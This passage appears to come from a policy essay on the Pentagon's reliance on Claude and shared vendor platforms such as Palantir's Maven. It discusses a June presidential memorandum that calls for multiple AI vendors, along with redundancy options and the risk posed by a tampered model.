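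In the SolarWinds case, the Pentagon could count its infected copies because Orion was a named product in its own file. Claude often reached contractors as part of other companies' software, so a company might not know it was using the model, and the Pentagon had to ask its suppliers to look for it. A search prompted by a real intrusion would take just as long.

In most respects this was an easy test, because Claude kept working throughout and Anthropic had offered to help with the move. After a real compromise, commanders would have to choose on the first day between a model they no longer trusted and no model at all. In March, during a war, they kept using Claude while the chief information officer was warning of catastrophic risk. Officials can fairly answer that the danger lay in future versions, but they could not say that if an intruder had tampered with the copy in use.

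### Several models behind the same parts

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump issued on June 5, directs agencies to bring in advanced models from multiple vendors quickly, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026) described an April draft that urged agencies to avoid the vulnerability of a single provider. NTD's *Trump Issues Memo to Accelerate AI Use for National Security* quotes Trump blaming the Biden administration's earlier memorandum for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". Agencies had 120 days, or until early October, to change their buying procedures to comply, MeriTalk reported.

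The case for this policy is good. It addresses Michael's complaint about being "single-threaded on one vendor", and a second model already in service shortens the gap when the first one fails. Removing Claude might have taken days instead of months if a rival had already been running alongside it in Maven. The arithmetic also shows a large benefit from going from one vendor to two.

The shared layers remain, though. ARY News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* lists Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the companies that the Pentagon cleared for Secret and Top Secret networks in May. Both rent out computers that run other companies' models, so they could be shared layers as well as extra suppliers. Users reach all three models on GenAI.mil through one portal, and they reach every model in Maven through Palantir.

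One argument for the designation fits these companies well. According to Thayer, the America First Policy Institute told the D.C. Circuit that a vendor able to withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology can be an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Anthropic had little of that power over the Claude copies already in use. A company that operates a classified cloud, or the platform through which commanders see the battlefield, has more. The argument supports limits on what each shared company can do alone, but it does not require the Pentagon to ban any of them.

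The June memorandum bars companies from altering a model in military use without prior approval, according to Engadget's *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*. This protects commanders from unexpected changes by an honest vendor, but an intruder would ignore the rule. It could also delay urgent fixes. It is unclear whether the rule covers the filters around a model, which OpenAI wants to update quickly on its classified service.

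Another provision could create a common cause of failure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the memorandum as requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. MeriTalk reports that agencies "may" do so, which would give officials more discretion. The provision might deter a vendor from backing out in the middle of a war, which is what the Pentagon fears. But if an AI-assisted strike went badly wrong and three vendors all restricted the same use, a mandatory rule could force the Pentagon to drop all three at once, even if their servers were separate.

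The memorandum also calls for adapting open models, which offer some insurance. Nobody can withdraw a copy the government already holds, so a weaker open model on a separate server could keep basic work going if the portal or the integrator failed. It would still make some of the same mistakes as the commercial models.

The Pentagon now has a rough idea of how long it takes to replace a model in Maven, but there is no public estimate for replacing Palantir or a classified cloud. The Pentagon could get one cheaply by switching off Maven at one headquarters for a day during an exercise and timing how long the staff take to rebuild the operational picture by other means.
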